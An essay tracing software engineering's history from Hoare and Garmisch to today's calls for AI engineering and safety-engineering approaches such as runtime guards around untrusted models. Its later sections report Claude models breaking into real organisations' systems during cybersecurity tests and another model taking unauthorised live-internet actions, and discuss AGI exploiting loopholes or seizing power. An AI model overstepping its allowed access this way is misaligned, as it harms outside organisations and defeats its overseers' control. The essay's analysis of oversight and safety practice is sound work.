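The predictions about reliability were too gloomy. In 1981 Hoare said that programmers could now prove their programs correct with as much certainty as an engineer has about a bridge. Few did, yet software kept growing and mostly worked. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) set out to explain why. He wrote that the problem of program correctness had proved "far less serious than predicted" (quoted by the computer scientist Regehr).

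AcaWiki, a site that summarises research papers, gives the figures behind Hoare's puzzle. Professional programs contained roughly one to ten correctable errors per thousand lines, and any one of them could have been disastrous. But of several thousand deaths attributed to dependence on computers, only about ten were attributed to software errors. This count depends on what people call a software error. If someone dies because a program correctly followed a bad specification, an investigator may classify the death differently.

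Hoare's explanation was that programmers had done what other engineers do. They reviewed designs, ran a wide range of targeted tests, and programmed defensively, adding checks that would be unnecessary if everything else were right. They also kept fixing errors in products already in wide use.

That last practice helps explain how a program can contain thousands of errors and still run for months. Users soon run into and report the errors that common actions trigger, so the ones that remain tend to be errors few people ever meet. This works less well for a system that has a single customer or must be right the first time. It also gives little protection against an attacker who looks for the rare errors.

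Hoare still valued formal methods as a way of understanding good practice, but found that proof played only a small direct part in large-scale programming. Proof survived as a specialism where failure would have serious consequences. GEC Alsthom used it for the software controlling the speed and switching of France's 6,000 electric trains. The British firm Praxis tried to prove part of an air traffic control design correct and could not, which revealed that the design was wrong before the system was built. About twenty years after Hoare's paper, Cook, who writes on applied mathematics and computing, found that systems had become far larger and formal methods were still uncommon.

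Randell gave a related explanation in his 2018 retrospect on Garmisch. Nearly all the systems that worried people in 1968 were built for one customer and were ambitious from the start. Packaged software came later. These products usually start simple and compete for buyers, thousands of whom in effect test them for free, and the better ones survive and improve. Randell thought the results often far surpassed the systems that had caused concern at Garmisch, but he added that criminals had benefited, in ways nobody there had foreseen, from so many people using the same few products.

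One-off systems still failed in familiar ways. Randell's example was the National Programme for IT in England's health service, which was supposed to provide shared records and other services for 50 million patients. In 2006 he and other professors called for an independent review. The programme's managers agreed that a review could be useful, but senior officials ruled it out. In 2011 the government effectively disbanded the programme, which had met very few of its goals.

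The contrast between packages and one-off systems is real, but Randell's comparison probably exaggerates it. People forget a package that fails in the market, while a failed government system gets a parliamentary inquiry. A fair comparison would count the failed packages too. Randell did acknowledge that some large one-off systems had succeeded.

### A profession without a licence

Software engineers have professional societies, accredited degrees and a code of ethics. Most do not need a licence, whereas in many countries a civil engineer needs one to sign off a bridge design. Parnas thought "Paid Software Developers" would be a more accurate title for them, because most had no relevant credentials and most of the licensed engineers among them had qualified in another discipline.

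A contributor to Communications of the ACM argued instead that software engineering had become a profession, but one separate from engineering. Software engineers need not study the material world as engineers do, through subjects such as chemistry, and they have a different code of ethics. The writer also credited the field's usefulness to methods that engineers do not use, which it had to develop to handle the enormous complexity of software.

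Supporters of licensing hope it would keep incompetent people away from dangerous systems and give engineers some standing to refuse unsafe work. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery opposed licensing the following year as premature, and doubted that it would improve software. Shapiro's history gives the objection some support, because an examination has to test agreed methods. But a licence need only test for minimum competence, which requires less agreement than agreeing on the best method. There was little demand for the licence. The American licensing boards introduced a software engineering examination in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after 81 people had taken it.

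Liability has also been weak, since software licences commonly disclaim responsibility for most losses. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive strengthens it by treating software as a product, so people harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply the directive. Liability falls mainly on manufacturers, so the change could make companies more careful without making programming a licensed profession.

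### AI agents and the complaints of 1968

AI agents have now made some large programming jobs much faster. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner reported that he supervised Anthropic's Claude as it translated about 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into Rust in 11 days. Harr's fastest group at Bell Laboratories wrote 2,270 words of program per man-year. Even at one word per line, Bun would have taken them more than 230 man-years. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because Harr's group was designing something new, while Claude started from a program that already defined most of what the new one had to do. For work of this kind, agents help with the complaints about cost, lateness and coordinating hundreds of programmers. They help less with Ross's complaint that people specify a system before they understand what they need.

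Reliability remains a problem too. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Much of the increase may come from better searching rather than worse programs, and attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of the flaws. But software had seemed reliable partly because people seldom ran into the errors that remained. AI agents can now search for those errors deliberately, and someone still has to fix each one, test the repair and get it to users.

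## Does AI safety need an engineering discipline of this kind?

In *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, Dingler (2026) compares today's work with language models to programming before the software crisis. A prompt is the written instruction that a developer or user gives a language model, and companies now build prompts into their products. Dingler thinks many of these companies treat prompts as a matter of clever wording, when they should specify and test them like other software.

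Dingler's examples are persuasive. In May 2025 someone at xAI changed the prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without review, and the bot began putting political content into thousands of unrelated conversations. An application can also break when nobody has changed its prompt. GPT-4's accuracy on one fixed task fell from 84 to 51 per cent between its March and June 2023 versions.

Dingler also gives an economic reason why developers test so little. Rerunning ordinary software tests costs almost nothing, but testing a prompt means paying for many model calls each time. Dingler says conventional software engineering never faced this problem, though computer time was also expensive in the 1960s.

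In *Promptware Engineering* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues announce a "promptware crisis", in which developers write prompts by trial and error. They cite a study of real projects whose developers documented only 21.9 per cent of their prompt changes. Like the people who announced the software crisis in the 1960s, they also propose a remedy, in this case software engineering. *A Case Study on AI Engineering Practices* (2023) starts from Bauer's 1968 definition of software engineering but does not mention a crisis.

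Most calls for AI engineering don't mention 1968, so the comparison with Garmisch is mostly implicit. The best-funded effort is that of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre in the United States. It leads a national initiative to make AI engineering a professional discipline, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021). Gaston, the division's new director, argues in *The Beginnings of AI Engineering* (2021) that the technology requires such a discipline. Programmers give traditional software explicit instructions and can take it apart to study it, he writes, whereas a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data and is opaque and unpredictable. Brown, writing for the British computing society BCS, makes a similar case. NITRD's *U.S. Leadership in Software Engineering & AI Engineering* (2024),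 a report on a workshop of American agencies and companies, calls for redefining software engineering. Michael Jordan of Berkeley, who called for a new engineering discipline in a widely read 2018 essay, used civil and chemical engineering as precedents.

These writers mainly want AI products that work as intended and that developers can maintain. Dingler, for example, suggests requiring at least 95 per cent of a model's outputs to have the right format. A service that answers a million requests a day could meet this standard and still produce 50,000 badly formed answers. Safety engineers start from the harm a system could do, and they ask for much more. Aircraft engineers may have to show that a failure will probably never happen in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type.

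### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have spent decades working on assurance, the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how engineers establish that a system such as an autopilot is safe enough.

The engineers first describe the autopilot's environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the crew, the sensors, and how often the sensors fail. They state what the autopilot must do in that environment, and then look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command. They write safety requirements to remove each hazard or make it rare enough. Then they check that the requirements cover all the hazards, including any that the safety measures create, such as the failure of a fire suppression system.

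The engineers then specify how the system will work, build it, and verify that it meets the requirements. The last step is an assurance case, a structured argument that this work justifies the claim that the system is safe. The people who decide whether the aircraft may fly can challenge the argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, although the industry relies mainly on code reviews and testing and does very little formal proof. They trace the failures to the requirements. Before the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. This is close to Ross's complaint at Garmisch that people specify systems before they understand them.

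AI makes both halves of this process harder. Nobody knows in detail how a trained model produces its behaviour, so engineers cannot verify it as they verify ordinary code. A general-purpose model is also used in many different environments. Its maker cannot list the hazards of every hospital, bank or laboratory that might use it, so it has to leave much of that work to the people who build applications.

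*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) concludes that engineers should stop pursuing "safe AI" and work on the safe use of AI. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted black box and adding a guard, a separate component that checks the model's outputs while the system runs. If the system has a definite purpose, such as planning deliveries, engineers can work out what harm it could do and how dependable it must be. They can then arrange its parts so that no single failure causes an accident.

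This gets harder as the model makes up more of the system. When a product is little more than a language model with a thin layer of software around it, developers tend to build the protections into the model through further training. In a 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby compared relying on such adjustments to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They expect the protections to be imperfect because a model has huge numbers of defects, each of them rare.

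Bloomfield and Rushby's approach works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A conventional program can check whether a delivery plan exceeds a lorry's capacity, however the AI arrived at the plan. But a guard for a self-driving car may need AI to recognise what is on the road. If the guard and the main system are trained on similar data, they may well fail on the same inputs, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Bloomfield and Rushby rightly ask for guards that are different from the main system and demonstrably more reliable, but such guards may be hard to build. They also admit that correctness is hard even to specify for a general assistant, which may do anything a person can do at a computer.

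Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology takes a similar position from system safety, the tradition that treats safety as a property of the whole system, including people and organisations. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, to AI. One is that a system can be reliable but unsafe, or safe even though some of its parts are unreliable. For example, people can use an accurate face recognition system to persecute others. Pilots can fly safely even when weather forecasts are wrong, because they get new measurements and train for sudden changes.

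Dobbe's best example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Most reporting focused on the test driver, who was looking at a phone. The official investigators also named the driver's conduct as the probable cause, but criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision and doing too little about drivers who came to trust the automation too much. A safety programme that examined only the car's vision model would have missed all of this.

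Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticised the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, for defining safety mainly by what models output. He concluded that many critical applications would do better with simpler systems, which seems right. He also concluded that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron, since nobody can judge safety without knowing the context of use. This goes too far, because some dangers exist in almost any context. A model that can explain how to make a biological weapon is a hazard wherever a malicious person can reach it. Bloomfield and Rushby also insist on context, but they say that engineers still expect the metal in an aircraft part to be of high quality whatever the part is for. Work on the model itself could similarly make it safer across different uses.

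### What should the system do?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that people worried about AI catastrophe were making a terrible mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other fields. In 2022 he called for hundreds of pages of specification, with acceptable error rates for each use. Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, replied that this would not work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI as capable as the most able people.

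Byrnes used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, where he saw how colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor package for a probe into the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what a device should do in every situation that mattered, and what heat, vibration or radiation it would meet. They used models to predict its performance from the properties of its components. They designed tests to produce many measurements, which they compared with the predictions to find anything missing from the models.

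An AGI does not meet the first of these conditions. Byrnes imagines one that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AGI would be valuable because it could do things that nobody knew how to specify.

Byrnes still thinks the engineers' practices are necessary. The probe's sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, and AGIs would have to behave well the first time they had a chance to take power irreversibly. He suspects that a specification would have to describe an AGI's motives or disposition rather than its individual actions, but he does not know how anyone would write or check one.

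One objection is that engineers need only specify what the system must never do. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed to Leveson's methods, which start from unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible. Byrnes had already answered a version of this objection, arguing that a capable AGI would find loopholes in the letter of any list of prohibitions, and that nobody knows how to make one reliably follow the spirit of even a single prohibition. This is a good answer if the rule depends on the AGI obeying it, but a weaker one if engineers can enforce the rule without the AGI's cooperation. They could, for instance, cut off its network access, although an AGI running a company would need that access.

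Another commenter suggested aiming only to make a model 99.99 per cent reliable on a narrow task. Byrnes compared this to testing a car only on a warm, dry indoor track. The car might be 99.99 per cent reliable there and still fail in cold rain. To predict how it will behave in the rain without trying it, engineers have to understand why it works. Narrow reliability is still useful for products that are used only in conditions like those they were tested in, and most current applications are closer to that than to running Amazon.

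A third commenter observed that AI companies already write very long specifications of how their chatbots should behave, so many people will be sceptical of abstract arguments that future systems will be different. Byrnes's argument depends on a large difference between the conditions in which people can safely test an AGI and those in which it will act. If those conditions stay similar, trial and error may be enough.

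David Manheim went further and argued that AI is not software at all. In *Technologies and Terminology*, written with help from Abram Demski, he conceded that he had misstated the case and accepted a reader's comparison that an AI system is software in roughly the way a human being is chemistry. The description is true, but people do not usually explain one another's decisions by chemistry, and reading a model's code will not explain much of what it does. Software engineers still have plenty to do, because a model always runs inside conventional software that someone has to build and configure correctly.

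### When a test reached the real internet

In July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations while being tested for hacking ability. In September Anthropic added a fourth case and analysed all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the public versions.

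Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what the company intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

The misconfiguration is a familiar engineering fault. Someone could have checked for it by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment before starting, as software teams routinely do. A hazard analysis would also have covered what would happen if the isolation failed. The testers were relying heavily on the isolation because they had turned the safeguards off. A second, independent barrier against outgoing connections could have contained the error. This is easy to say afterwards, but aircraft engineers already apply the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.

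Finding the incidents was partly an engineering problem too. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts and at first missed the fourth case. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.

The models' disregard of the evidence is a different kind of fault, because there was no faulty line of code for a reviewer to find. Engineers could write a requirement that a model must stop when its surroundings may be real, but they would then have to decide how much evidence is enough. They could also only test the model on examples, which cannot verify that it will comply in a situation it has not met before. The false description of the environment made the problem worse, and better test design could correct that.

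A separate incident shows the limits of the engineering remedies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it access, so a check for accidental connections would have found nothing wrong. They could have restricted which sites it could reach, but such restrictions help less when the task requires broad access. A discipline modelled on 1968 would probably have caught the misconfiguration in the other incident, but it has no method for dealing with the model's judgement.

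### Theory and time

AI developers have no theory of how training shapes behaviour that compares with the foundations of older branches of engineering. They sell models while researchers are still looking for such a theory, a practice that resembles the "telescoping" David and Fraser complained about at Garmisch.

Some theory is starting to appear. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It proposes a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread in a model during reinforcement learning (training by reward). The framework predicts that with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

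A guarantee of this kind would be a step towards what Byrnes asks for, but it would be only as good as the specification and world model behind it. Byrnes thinks nobody is anywhere close to the understanding an AGI would require.

People disagree about how much time there is. One commenter on Byrnes's essay, who had worked on high-reliability computer systems, thought that in about five years the field would either be doing this kind of engineering, have paused AI to work out how, or soon be gambling with human survival. In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby called existential threats from AI remote, because current technology was far from real intelligence, and described the attention to them as a distraction. Their estimate looks less reliable now that Claude has translated Bun in 11 days.

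Software engineering still had no agreed method a quarter-century after Garmisch. If AI engineering develops at that pace, it will come far too late for the commenter's timetable. It would also be late for Bloomfield and Rushby, who want urgent research on the harm that systems only slightly more powerful than those of 2025 could do.

If much more capable AI arrives soon, Bloomfield and Rushby's advice will not be enough. Their guards would still be useful against today's systems, but a guard that works for a delivery planner may not contain an AI more capable than the people who designed it.

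AI safety can build on the methods safety engineers already use to analyse hazards and add independent barriers, and companies can apply those methods to test environments now. AI could also do some of the work faster. But Bloomfield and Rushby think hazard analysis and safety requirements depend on human skill and experience. If AI takes over that work as well, engineers will need a way to check its judgement about which hazards matter. The incidents at Anthropic involved a failure of much the same kind of judgement.
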